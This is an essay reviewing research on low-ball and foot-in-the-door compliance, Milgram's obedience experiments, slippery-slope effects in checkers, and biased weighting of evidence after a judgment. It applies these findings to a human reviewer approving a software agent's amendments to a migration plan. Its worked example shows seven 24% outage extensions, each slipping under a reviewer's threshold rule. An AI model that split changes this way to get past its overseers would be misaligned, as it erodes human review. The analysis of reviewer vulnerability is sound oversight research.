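What people learn about the requester can explain part of a foot-in-the-door effect, but it is a poor explanation for the low-ball effect. Someone who changes the terms after people agree gives them a reason to trust him less, so what they learn should make them more likely to refuse.

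### The yes has to be spoken

In all three experiments, the low-ball group, unlike the control group, had heard and agreed to an attractive version of the request before hearing the real one. Burger and Cornelius (2003) separated the effect of agreeing from the effect of hearing the attractive version by interrupting some people before they could answer.

A caller phoned students who lived on campus and asked them to walk three miles for charity. One group had the chance to answer, and then learned that the walks started at eight on a weekend morning. The caller gave a second group the same information in the same order but went on to the starting time before they could respond. The control group heard the time before the caller asked them anything. Propaganda for Change's *Now buy me some biscuits* (2015), a post by psychology students at the University of Warwick, gives the results:

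| What happened before the student learned the time | Agreed to the walk |
|---|---|
| The student could answer the request | 23 of 58 (39.7%) |
| The caller interrupted before any answer | 10 of 69 (14.5%) |
| No earlier request | 14 of 89 (15.7%) |

The first and last of these counts match those in Burger and Caputo's meta-analysis. The whole effect came from the chance to say yes to the attractive version, and hearing that version first made no visible difference by itself.

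This is also the closest the low-ball research comes to comparing a reviewer who approved a plan with an equally informed one who didn't. The first two groups knew the same things and had the same reasons to be annoyed with the caller, so the 25-point gap between them estimates a commitment effect better than a comparison with the control group would. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the effect came from deciding or from speaking, because some of the interrupted students may not have made up their minds.

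The group sizes are a reason for some caution. If the experimenters assigned students to the three groups with equal probability, sizes as uneven as 58, 69 and 89 would be unusual. Leaving out students who refused the first request could produce such sizes, and it would make the low-ball group look more willing than it was. If the low-ball group had started with 89 students and the missing 31 had all refused, its rate would be 26%, not 40%, and the difference from the control group would no longer be significant. If only 14 were missing, the rate would be 32% and the difference would still be significant.

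In another experiment by Burger and Cornelius, 38 of 49 people (77.6%) agreed after the low-ball procedure, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) in the control group. Again, people the requester interrupted agreed significantly less often than those who had stated their agreement.

*Effects of Others' Requests*, a section of a psychology textbook, draws the stronger conclusion from this work that worsening an offer before anyone has agreed to it reduces compliance, because the good offer makes the real one look bad. The charity-walk experiment doesn't support this, since 14.5% and 15.7% are practically the same.

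### The size of the effect

Burger and Caputo pooled 19 comparisons from published studies. After a low-ball, 491 of 914 people (53.7%) agreed to the request on its worse terms, compared with 272 of 835 (32.6%) who heard those terms at the start. The odds of agreeing were 2.41 times as high after a low-ball, and the correlation between low-balling and agreeing was 0.21.

They added up the raw counts, which can mislead when studies differ in how demanding the request was and in how they divided people between groups. It made little difference here, since averaging the differences within each study, with more weight on larger studies, gives 22 points instead of 21. Leaving out the most extreme result, a study on smokers in which 75% agreed after a low-ball and 4% without one, lowers that average to 20.

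A more serious problem is that the analysis covers only published articles in English and does not correct for publication bias. Many of the studies had only 20 or 30 people per group. Burger and Caputo mention no preregistered replication of any low-ball experiment. It is reassuring that several teams have obtained the effect with their own procedures, but all of them could choose their analysis after seeing the data. If the low-ball effect shrank as much as the median correlation did in the large replication project on the social and behavioural sciences, it would be about 8 percentage points.

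The effect also seems to depend on how much worse the terms become. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked for donations to the American Cancer Society. They asked the control group for $2. They first asked three other groups for a smaller amount, then asked those who agreed to give more for a special programme, bringing the total to $2.

| First amount requested | Gave $2 |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | 10.8% |
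| $1.00 | 18.9% |
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $2.00 (control) | 26.3% |

The trend across the three low-ball groups is clear (*p* ≈ 0.003), but the advantage of starting at $1.50 over asking for $2 directly could well be due to chance. The extra money was for a separate programme, so the experiment resembles foot-in-the-door as much as low-ball.

Burger and Caputo found a similar pattern in the five comparisons where the cost rose by at least half. People agreed less often after a low-ball (27.6%) than without one (35.5%), though the difference was not significant. Two of these comparisons came from Motes and Woodside (1979), who studied buyers, the people the technique was supposed to work on. In one, 5% agreed after a low-ball and 20% without one. In the other, 10% agreed in both conditions.

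Burger and Caputo suggest two reasons why a large increase might fail. People may feel tricked and do the opposite of what the requester wants, which psychologists call reactance. Or they may compare the new price with the old one and find a big jump unreasonable. Nobody had tested either idea directly. If the pattern is real, the earlier approval should do little to help a single amendment that extends an outage from two hours to nine, but it could help a small amendment more.

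### Bound to the act or to the person

Cialdini and his colleagues preferred to explain the effect by commitment to the act. In their account, someone who freely agrees to do something becomes attached to doing it, and stays attached after the terms that persuaded her no longer apply. They rejected explanations based on self-perception and on cognitive dissonance.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs contradict each other or what they have done. According to the theory, they reduce it by changing a belief or an action. *Effects of Others' Requests* applies this to the low-ball: after agreeing to buy, a customer sets aside her doubts and exaggerates the product's value, so when the price goes up she wants it more than she did at first. Oddly, the textbook gives this as the interpretation that experiments by Cialdini and his colleagues suggest.

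The importance of free choice fits dissonance theory. A person who acted under pressure can blame the pressure, so she has no contradiction to resolve. But the students who chose study A had an excellent reason, double credit, so they should have felt little need to talk themselves into liking it. Timing is another difficulty for the theory. A car buyer may have an hour to grow attached to the car, while a student on the phone learns about the early start almost immediately. The direct test would be to measure how much people value the act after they agree to it but before the terms change. Most low-ball experiments took place in the field, with people who didn't know they were in a study, so researchers had little opportunity to ask.

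Burger and Petty (1981) proposed that people feel bound to the person they said yes to, because agreeing to a request is partly a promise to do that person a favour, and the promise still stands when the terms change. To test this, they offered students course credit for taking part in an experiment, then told them that there would be no credit and asked again. Either the same person or a different one announced the new terms. The percentages are of all 20 students in each group, including those who refused the first offer.

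| Who announced the loss of credit | Agreed at first | Agreed without credit |
|---|---|---|
| The same experimenter | 65% | 55% |
| A different experimenter | 70% | 15% |
| No earlier offer | | 20% |

When a different experimenter announced the change, the effect disappeared. This is hard to explain by commitment to the act or by dissonance. The students had agreed to the same study in both cases, and any who had persuaded themselves that it was worthwhile should still have thought so when someone else announced the change. Foot-in-the-door seems to differ, since the billboard experiment found a large effect with two unrelated requesters.

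Another of their experiments varied whether people had kept their promise. A representative of a multiple sclerosis charity asked students in a dormitory to hang a poster on their doors. He gave some students a poster immediately and told others that he had just run out but would bring one shortly. Ten to fifteen minutes later, either he or a colleague asked for volunteers to work that evening, and told the students still waiting that there were no posters left. Only students who were still waiting and heard the second request from the same man volunteered more often than people who hadn't been asked for anything before. An obligation to the man can explain this result, but commitment to hanging a poster can't, because the evening's work was a different task.

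How the requester announces the worse terms may also matter. Dolinski describes a study by Maj (2002) in which a bookshop employee offered students exam materials for $15 and had interested students write their names on a list. He later told them that the real price was $20 and that they could cancel. When he apologised and explained that he had mixed up two prices, 62.5% bought the materials. When he only stated the new price, just under 25% did, compared with almost 34% of students who had heard $20 from the start. Maj obtained similar results in a second experiment. So a written yes alone did not produce the effect. Dolinski takes this as further evidence that the relationship with the requester explains the effect. But the apology came with an explanation, which makes an honest mistake more believable, so the students may have been less suspicious.

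Obligation to a person does not easily explain one of the original results, though. Students who had chosen study A could have switched to B, which was more attractive, and still have helped the same researchers for an hour. If they felt only that they owed the researchers a favour, either study would have met that obligation. Their decision to stay with A suggests some attachment to the option itself, unless they felt that they had promised to do A in particular.

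Burger and Caputo add a third possibility, self-presentation, in which people worry that backing out will make them look insincere, cheap or lazy. *Preferences for Consistency*, an economics working paper, models a related idea, that people act consistently because it signals personal and intellectual strength. One of its experiments found that other people value consistency and that participants anticipate this. That makes the motive plausible, but the experiment did not test the low-ball procedure.

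The interrupted phone calls fit the self-presentation account well, because a caller who never heard a yes can't accuse anyone of going back on it. They also fit the other accounts, since saying yes aloud could strengthen a commitment to the act or to the caller. In a more decisive experiment, a second person would mention knowing about the earlier yes and then announce the new terms. The low-ball effect should persist if it comes from worry about looking unreliable, but not if it comes from a sense of obligation to the first requester.

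## Demands and misconduct that grow in small steps

In the low-ball experiments, people seemed to resist when a demand grew by half or more at once. A requester could try to avoid this resistance by splitting a large increase into many small ones and asking people to agree to each. Accepting a severe demand in this way is called graduated compliance. The usual example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, in which most people seemed willing to give a stranger dangerous electric shocks after a long series of weaker ones. But a man in a grey coat was also ordering them to continue, so the small steps are only one possible explanation.

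### Thirty switches

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the baseline version of the experiment. Forty men from the New Haven area came to what they thought was a study of memory. Each met an accomplice posing as another volunteer, and a rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

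The teacher had to test the learner's memory for word pairs and give him a shock for every wrong answer, announcing the voltage first and moving up one switch each time. The shock generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. Its labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". No current reached the learner, but the teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock himself. He had also practised on a short list that took him up to 105 volts, before starting again at 15.

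The learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again after 315 volts and then made no further sound. Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the last reply, the experimenter ended the session.

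Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict how many people would go all the way to 450 volts, and their average guess was 1.2%. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did.

| Last shock the man gave | Men who got that far | Men who then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 285 volts | 40 | 0 |
| 300 volts | 40 | 5 |
| 315 volts | 35 | 4 |
| 330 volts | 31 | 2 |
| 345 volts | 29 | 1 |
| 360 volts | 28 | 1 |
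| 375 volts | 27 | 1 |
| 390 to 435 volts | 26 | 0 |
| 450 volts | 26 | (end of the series) |

### Gilbert's explanation

In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert argued that the gradual increase in shocks was an important reason people obeyed in Milgram's experiments. The first switch does almost nothing, so a participant has no reason to refuse it, and the second is barely stronger. If he wants to stop at 195 volts, he has to explain why 195 is wrong when he thought 180 was acceptable a minute ago. He faces the same problem at every switch, because each adds only 15 volts and stopping at any of them suggests that he should have stopped earlier.

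This argument contains two separate claims. The first is that giving the earlier shocks makes a person more willing to give the next, as in a foot-in-the-door experiment with many requests. If so, people who have worked up to a severe shock should be more willing to give it than people who are ordered to give it straight away. The second is that a series of equal steps has no natural place to stop. If so, people should stop more often when something makes one step different from the others.

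Milgram's results can't test the first claim, because he used the same kind of series throughout. They do show that small steps are not sufficient to make people go to the end, since the steps were the same size in versions where nobody did and in versions where nearly everybody did. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the end, at 450 volts. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, give a range of 0% to 92.5% across versions.

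In one version of his experiment, Milgram let 40 teachers choose the voltage themselves. They had the same 30 switches and could have gone up 15 volts at a time, but only one of them went to 450. Small steps alone weren't enough to get most people to the highest voltage without someone telling them to keep going, although the steps might still have made the orders more effective.

### Asking for the severe shock immediately

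The direct way to test Gilbert's idea is to skip the early switches. In 2016, the psychologists Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski published an experiment that compared a gradual series of shocks with a single serious one. It did not confirm his idea, and in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) they noted that his explanation still lacked empirical support. In *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), they reported two more studies of what people would do if the experimenter told them to start with the 150-volt switch, without the nine weaker shocks. Neither study supported the hypothesis.

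The gradual series' lack of a detectable advantage is stronger evidence against a commitment effect than it may seem. People in a gradual series also learn that nothing terrible happened at 120 or 135 volts, which could reasonably make them more willing to continue. If learning and commitment both make people more willing to continue, the result shows little sign of either, unless some other influence cancelled them out.

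The main weakness is that almost everyone in these experiments complies. In shortened versions of Milgram's procedure, the same researchers have seen about 90% of people reach 150 volts, which leaves little room to detect any difference. With 40 people per group, as in some of their other work, compliance would have to fall from 90% to about 72% before the difference was statistically significant. A true effect of 10 percentage points would usually go undetected. But Gilbert's argument is interesting mainly because it could explain why so many people obeyed when almost nobody expected them to. If the small steps were the main reason, compliance with an immediate demand should have fallen sharply, and experiments designed to find such a drop would very likely have detected it.

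The tests cover only the first third of the series, since 150 volts is the tenth switch of 30 and is labeled "Strong Shock". Ethical limits prevent anyone from testing whether people would press 450 volts as their first act, and the steps may matter more there. People might accept 150 volts from a respectable researcher without preparation but balk at 450 volts, which is labeled "XXX".

### Where people stopped

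Gilbert's second claim has better support. In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer reanalysed eight of Milgram's experiments and found that people who refused were most likely to do so at 150 volts. In these versions, unlike the baseline, the learner complained aloud, and he first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Across the eight experiments, overall obedience was lower where more people stopped at 150 volts. This was not true of any other voltage, including the later ones at which the learner's cries grew more pained.

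In the baseline experiment, the first sign of protest and the first refusals both came at 300 volts. When Milgram moved the first protest earlier, the point at which people stopped also moved earlier, even though the steps were the same size. This suggests that people respond to an event that gives them a reason to stop, and that rising voltage alone does little to remind them how far they have gone. Packer thought the learner's demand mattered because it raised the question of his right to leave. This is plausible, though another kind of interruption might also have had some effect.

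Most people who went past the learner's first demand continued to the end. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, puts the figure at 79%. In the version that later researchers copied, that means 26 of the 33 people who continued past 150 volts. Overriding the demand once may have made them more likely to override it again. But, as with the lenient and strict reviewers, many of the people most likely to refuse had already dropped out, so we would expect a high rate among the rest even if their earlier choice had no influence. Either explanation could also account for the fall in refusals after 315 volts in the baseline experiment.

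The amendments to the migration plan differ in a similar way. Extending the outage only makes it longer, and there is no obvious length at which a reviewer must object. Sending customer data to a contractor's tool is a different kind of change, because the data had previously stayed on the company's servers. If Packer's finding applies here, the reviewer is more likely to stop and think about sharing the data than about adding a ninth hour to the outage, regardless of which is more dangerous.

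### Partial repeats

In 2009, Jerry Burger designed a milder version of Milgram's experiment around the 150-volt point, when the learner first demands to be released. He stopped everyone after they had responded to that demand, and treated willingness to continue as a sign of what they would have done later. Uzelac and Yang report that 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

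With 40 people in each group, the data fit anything from a fall of about 31 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so they don't establish that obedience has stayed the same. If 79% of Burger's willing participants had continued to 450 volts, the overall rate would have been about 55%, but his changes to the procedure make this assumption doubtful. His participants heard at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50, and their sample shock was 15 volts instead of 45 (Medical Xpress, 2008). The psychologist Arthur Miller thought there were "simply too many differences" for precise comparisons.

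Polish researchers later got even higher rates. Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland*, reports that 90% of 80 participants pressed all ten switches. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) found the same rate among 40 people in the ordinary version. The rate was 77.5% among another 40 who had first taught the learner the material themselves. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.13), but the experimenter had to urge the second group to continue significantly more often. The researchers had expected this because someone who teaches the material may feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes.

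These studies are good evidence that people will still go to 150 volts under a researcher's direction. But all of them kept the small steps and changed other things, so they can't show whether the steps are the reason.

### Did people believe in the shocks?

Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, participants believed the shocks were real. This matters because willingness to give shocks known to be fake would be little evidence of how people come to do harm. When he asked how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, the average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. He also described men who sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

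In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire covering the whole series of experiments, only 56.1% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was, about 14% thought he probably or certainly wasn't, and the rest weren't sure. Full belief was less common among those who had obeyed to the end (47.9%) than among those who had refused (62.5%). In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's research assistant and also found that people who believed in the shocks tended to stop earlier.

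These answers can be unreliable, because someone who has just learned that he was prepared to electrocute a stranger has a strong reason to remember that he never really believed the shocks were real. Part of the difference in belief between the two groups may therefore be a result of what they did rather than a cause of it.

Trembling and other signs of distress don't prove that Milgram's participants were sure the shocks were real, either. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had people give shocks to a computer-generated learner who obviously could not feel anything. Uzelac and Yang report that participants who could see and hear her were more upset, and complied less, than those who communicated with her by text. People can therefore show stress at hurting someone they know to be unreal, though Milgram's participants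 were probably more worried than that.

Participants who doubt that the shocks are real mainly add noise to a test of Gilbert's argument. A person who thinks the machine is fake will press 150 volts whether or not he has pressed 15 first. If one participant in five were like this, a true difference of 20 points among the others would appear as 16, so a large effect would still be visible. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a procedure that avoids the problem by delivering real electric shocks to another person, with no cover story. Using it to compare a gradual series with an immediate demand would test the argument better than any shortened copy of Milgram's experiment, as long as the shocks stayed mild.

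### The man giving the orders

Milgram attributed his results to obedience. He proposed that people under an authority can enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and feeling less responsible for the outcome. His experiments support some role for the authority. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, about one person in five continued to the end. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, nobody did. Haslam and colleagues' analysis found eight factors that made a difference, and four concerned the experimenter: how directive, legitimate and consistent he was, and how far away he was.

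It is less clear why people obey. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and others argue that participants cooperate because they identify with science and think the research is worthwhile. But *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in obedience between a university and another setting, or between a scientific study and a marketing test. That is hard to reconcile with a theory in which scientific goals are the main reason people obey, although participants may have seen some value in the marketing test too.

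The experimenter used the fourth reply, "You have no other choice, you must go on," only on people who had just resisted the first three. It was the only one of the four that was plainly an order, and critics of the agentic state often point out that it failed while the politer ones often succeeded. But the people who heard it were the most determined to refuse, so we can't tell from its failure whether an order is worse at producing obedience than a request. *Becoming a teacher* suggests it may also have failed because the experimenter had earlier promised that people could withdraw at any time.

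Another view is that participants wanted to stop but dreaded confronting the experimenter. Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, describe a conflict between two unpleasant options, hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter. According to *Becoming a teacher*, an average of 54.61% went to the end in conditions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, and 11.25% where it didn't. Small steps might make this problem worse, because the next 15 volts never looks worse than an argument, so a person who dislikes confrontation can always put it off for one more switch.

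That would be a third way for gradual change to matter, without any commitment to earlier shocks or failure to notice that they are getting stronger. Each delay does only a little harm, so someone may plan to refuse soon and never do it. A reviewer who finds it awkward to send a plan back could fall into the same pattern. But the pattern depends on refusal being awkward, and it is easier to refuse a text message from a software agent than a man standing in the room.

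The highest obedience rate in Milgram's series, 92.5%, came from a version in which another person pressed the switches and the participant only helped with the memory test. People who take part in a harmful process without performing the harmful act may be less likely to object. This is a reason to study people who check or approve actions, but most research on small steps has looked at the people who carry them out.

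### Checking somebody else's estimates

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's 2009 paper *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* reports the best-known experiments on people who check others' work. Participants had to approve or reject another person's estimates of how much money was in a series of jars of coins. The estimators earned more for high estimates, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The checkers could also earn money by approving high estimates, even ones they found hard to believe.

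The experimenters set the estimates so that one group of checkers saw figures that started out reasonable and became a little more inflated each round, while another group saw figures that stayed reasonable for a while and then jumped. By the last rounds, the estimates were inflated by the same amount for both groups. Gino and Bazerman reported, across four studies, that checkers were more likely to accept the inflated figures if the exaggeration had built up gradually. They called this the slippery-slope effect and argued that it happened at least partly because checkers didn't notice the change.

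On the face of it, this is the closest laboratory equivalent to approving one amendment after another. The checkers judged someone else's proposals, and no experimenter told them to say yes. They also had a conflict of interest that many reviewers share in a weaker form, since reviewers usually gain something if the project goes ahead.

But a commitment effect would produce the same result as a failure to notice, so the comparison leaves the cause unclear. By the time the inflation reached its full size, a checker in the gradual group might already have approved many exaggerated figures. To reject the next one, she would have had to treat her recent approvals as mistakes. A checker in the other group had approved only honest figures and could reject the first bad one without contradicting herself.

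Another possible explanation is that checkers were paid for approving. They may have seen that the figures were too high but felt able to take the money because no single increase was blatant. A sudden jump would have removed that excuse. Knowingly approving inflated figures probably needs a different remedy from failing to notice them.

A steady rise in errors is suspicious, as a sudden jump is, because honest errors go up and down. If ten errors are independent of one another, the chance that they arrive in rising order is one in 3,628,800. A difference in the strength of the evidence may therefore not justify the checkers' harsher treatment of the sudden jump. A checker who could measure each error and kept a record would easily spot the trend, but one who relied on her impression of the last round or two might miss it entirely.

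### How far to trust the result

In 2023, three behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada published evidence of manipulated data in four other papers that Gino had co-written. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in those papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, so the Harvard findings don't show whether its data are sound.

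The studies are small by present standards and predate routine preregistration, which would be reasons for caution whoever had run them. The findings about the other papers are a further reason, because a published result is only useful as evidence if we can assume that the data are genuine. It seems sensible to keep the design, which is good, but to treat the effect as a hypothesis until an independent team has repeated the experiments.

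The best-known independent tests of the slippery slope concern people's own misconduct, and their results conflict. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) ran four multi-round studies in which participants could cheat for money. They concluded that people are more likely to cheat seriously when the opportunities to cheat grow gradually, because they justify small offences and then extend those justifications to larger ones.

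Gradual steps don't always lead to more misconduct. In four experiments on bribery, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had to go through minor corruption first. One possible reason is that a series of bribes requires someone to overcome their scruples repeatedly, rather than once for a single large bribe.

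Neither set of studies is direct evidence of what a checker would do. A person who offers a bribe knows what she is doing, so she can't overlook it in the way Gino and Bazerman described. The conflicting results are more relevant to the commitment account, in which small offences should make large ones easier.

### How a change can escape notice

There is better evidence that people can miss gradual changes in general. In 2000, Daniel Simons and colleagues showed people pictures in which something changed slowly over 12 seconds. Observers often missed the change, even though they were looking for one and nothing blocked their view. Sudden movement normally draws attention to a change, but a slow fade produces no such signal. An approver is reading text rather than watching a scene, but she may depend on a similar signal if she looks mainly at what differs from the last version.

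Suppose the reviewer of the migration plan has a rule for routine changes to the outage. She approves an extension if it is less than 25% longer than the version she approved last, and investigates anything larger. The agent sends seven amendments, each of which lengthens the outage by 24%. After *n* of them, the outage in hours is

$$2 \times 1.24^{\,n}$$

which gives about 2.5 hours after the first amendment, 3.8 after the third and 9.0 after the seventh. She has approved the same nine-hour outage that was the first amendment in the original example, and her rule never told her to look more closely. A single request to go from two hours to nine would have been an increase of 350%.

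In this example, she has no attachment to her earlier approvals. A colleague who took over the file before the seventh amendment and used the same rule would approve it too. The commitment effect, as defined at the beginning, is therefore zero, even though she approved the full change only because it was split into seven parts. If the rule compared each new total with the original two hours, the second amendment would trigger a closer look because it brings the total increase to about 54%.

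Without a fixed rule, people's standards can also shift with the cases they see. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked participants to review research proposals and reject the unethical ones. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have let through earlier. The shift made these reviewers stricter, but if standards also follow recent cases in the other direction, a run of increasingly bold amendments would make the next bold one look normal.

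A shift like this can happen even when the reviewer sees exactly what the amendment does and remembers the original plan. She may have come to think that amendments like it are the sort of thing people approve. She might describe her judgment as experience, and she would be right if the earlier cases taught her something about the risks rather than just making them familiar.

### Telling the explanations apart

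To separate commitment from failure to notice and obedience, we can compare two reviewers facing the seventh extension of the outage. One has approved the first six, and the other has read them at the same pace while a colleague approved them. A commitment effect would appear as a difference between their decisions. Grzyb and Dolinski skipped the earlier steps in their experiments, so they tested commitment and the experience of the series together. They found no difference, which suggests that neither has a large effect at moderate levels of shock.

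If both reviewers are equally likely to say yes, they may both have lost track of the total. Experimenters can check this by showing half of the reviewers in each position the original two hours next to the proposed nine. This reminder should largely eliminate a failure to notice, but a commitment effect should mostly remain, because the reviewer already knows what she approved and may even become more defensive when reminded. A reviewer whose standards have shifted might pause at the comparison and then approve anyway, so the experimenters should also ask her what the original plan said.

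To test for obedience, a manager could tell some of the reviewers that the migration has to go ahead this weekend. If approval rises equally whether or not they have seen the earlier extensions, the pressure comes from the manager and the small steps add nothing. If it rises more among those who approved the earlier extensions, the manager's instruction and the small steps work together, as we would expect from Gilbert's argument. An experiment has to vary both to show whether a gradual series makes people more likely to obey. Milgram's experiments varied the authority many times but never the steps, and Gino and Bazerman's varied the steps without anyone giving orders.

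## How a stated judgment changes the weight given to later evidence

The compliance experiments measure whether people say yes, but a reviewer also keeps learning about a plan after she approves it. Suppose that two days after she approves the database migration, a test run garbles 3% of the addresses. She may give this result less weight than she would have before approving. This could happen even if she feels no obligation to the agent and has noticed every change to the plan.

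Psychologists have studied this mostly with simple tasks, such as judging numbers or moving dots. These tasks have a known right answer, so experimenters can work out how much weight a person gave to each piece of evidence, which would be very hard to do with a migration plan.

### Averaging sixteen numbers

Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, had people watch a series of two-digit numbers, each on screen for half a second. After eight numbers, a cue told them either to say whether the average so far was above or below 50, or just to press the space bar. Eight more numbers followed, and then they estimated the average of all sixteen. (Many trials stopped at the judgment and told people whether they were right, but the trials that continued gave no such feedback.)

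Bronfman and colleagues reported that later numbers influenced people's estimates less when they had just made a judgment than when they had just pressed the space bar. The estimates also became less accurate. In a second experiment, with visual evidence, choosing made people less likely to revise their decisions. People behaved as if they had multiplied the new evidence by a smaller number rather than added a fixed bonus to the side they had picked.

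Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed the data from 20 of the 21 participants and found that making a judgment increased the weight of the early numbers by about as much as it reduced the weight of the later ones. People relied more on the later numbers when they made no judgment and more on the early numbers when they made one. Their estimates followed the true average about equally strongly in both kinds of trial. The estimates could still have been less accurate after a judgment, because someone who splits the weight 70/30 between the two halves responds to the overall average as strongly as someone who splits it 50/50, but goes wrong whenever the halves differ.

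Closer attention to the early numbers can't explain the extra weight people gave them, because people didn't know which kind of trial they were in until those numbers had gone. Working out whether the average was above 50 may have fixed the early numbers in memory. Judging may also have left people with less attention for what came next, since it takes much more thought than pressing a space bar, even though the movement is similar. In a version of the task with moving dots, people's pupils widened more after a judgment than after a plain button press. That suggests the judgment was more arousing, which is consistent with either effort or commitment as the explanation.

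### Evidence that agrees and evidence that contradicts

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, tested whether making a judgment weakens all later evidence equally, as a distraction would, or whether the loss depends on which judgment the new evidence supports. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and said whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then watched another cloud and estimated the average direction of the two clouds.

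The model behind the analysis is a weighted sum:

$$\text{estimate} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_1$ is the evidence before the judgment and $x_2$ the evidence after it, both measured from the dividing line (50 in the number task). The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are how much each counts. If there is a general loss of sensitivity, $w_2$ is smaller after a judgment, whatever the new evidence is. If there is selective weighting, $w_2$ is larger when the new evidence falls on the side the person chose and smaller when it falls on the other.

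Suppose the first eight numbers average 56, so $x_1 = 6$, and a participant says "above 50". The next eight average either 43 ($x_2 = -7$) or 57 ($x_2 = 7$). If she keeps a weight of 0.5 on the early numbers, some invented weights for the later ones give these estimates:

| Weight on the later numbers | Later numbers average 43 | Later numbers average 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 always (correct) | 49.5 | 56.5 |
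| 0.4 always (general loss) | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| 0.4 if they contradict her, 0.6 if they agree (selective weighting) | 50.2 | 57.2 |

When the later numbers contradict her judgment, either bias leaves her estimate just above 50, although the true average is just below it, so contradicting evidence alone isn't enough to distinguish the biases. When the later numbers support her judgment, a general loss makes her estimate too low and selective weighting makes it too high. A reviewer with only a general loss would undervalue good news about her plan as well as bad news.

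The 2018 paper found selective weighting with both dots and numbers. In the dot task, new evidence that agreed with the choice counted for more than the evidence before it, and new evidence against the choice counted for less. The later analysis by Talluri and colleagues found that people with a larger general loss tended to show more selective weighting, so the two may have a common cause.

Talluri and colleagues also tested explanations in which choosing has no effect on how people weigh evidence. In one, someone who happens to see everything as slightly clockwise might judge the first cloud as clockwise and then misperceive the second in the same way. A model based on this explanation fit worse for nine of the ten participants. In another, choosing only shifts the final estimate a fixed distance toward the chosen side. That shift wouldn't change how well people tell a 10-degree motion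 from a 20-degree one, but participants did this better when the motion agreed with their choice.

The analysis included only ten of the sixteen people recruited, because two did not finish and another four gave estimates that barely followed the dots. Each person completed about 3,000 trials, so the individual estimates are fairly precise, but a sample of ten shows little about how much people vary. The number results came from the 2015 data, so they are not an independent replication. Yearsley and Pothos, who had no part in these studies, also concluded in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (2016) that making judgments along the way slows changes of belief.

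### When resistance is correct

Some resistance to new evidence is rational, because an earlier judgment summarises what a person already knows. Suppose the reviewer has read enough about the migration plan to put the odds that it is sound at 9 to 1. A test then gives a result that is three times as likely if the plan is unsound. Her odds should fall to 3 to 1, so she should still be 75% confident that the plan is sound. Someone who started at even odds and saw only the test would be 25% confident, and might think she was being stubborn.

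The number task included trials without a judgment, which rules out the explanation that people resisted the later numbers only because they already knew a lot. In both kinds of trial, people had seen eight numbers from the same distributions, so their earlier evidence was equally good. The only planned difference was whether they had to state a conclusion about it or just press the space bar. If prior knowledge alone caused the resistance, it should have been equally strong in both kinds of trial. The right answer was also a plain average, so each half deserved the same weight however confident people felt about the first.

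This comparison deals with the general loss, but selective weighting needs a further argument, because people might reasonably distrust new evidence that conflicts with what they have already learned. They had no reason to do so in the number task, since the computer drew the later numbers independently of the early ones. In the dot task, however, the experimenters left out the two most contradictory pairs of directions, so after a first cloud that moved 20 degrees clockwise, the next one moved 5 degrees clockwise on average. Anyone who had learned this would have had a slight reason to doubt contradicting motion.

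The selective weighting also followed people's stated choices, about 19% of which were wrong, more closely than it followed the true direction of the first cloud. This does not establish that the choice itself causes the bias, because a person's choice reflects what she thought she saw, and that impression could affect her later judgments even if nobody asked her to state it.

Impressions formed before a decision seem to affect how readily people reverse it. In *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022) studied people judging which of two things was brighter. People were slower and less willing to change their minds when the first moments of evidence had strongly supported their decision, even after seeing evidence that they were wrong (Medical Xpress, 2022).

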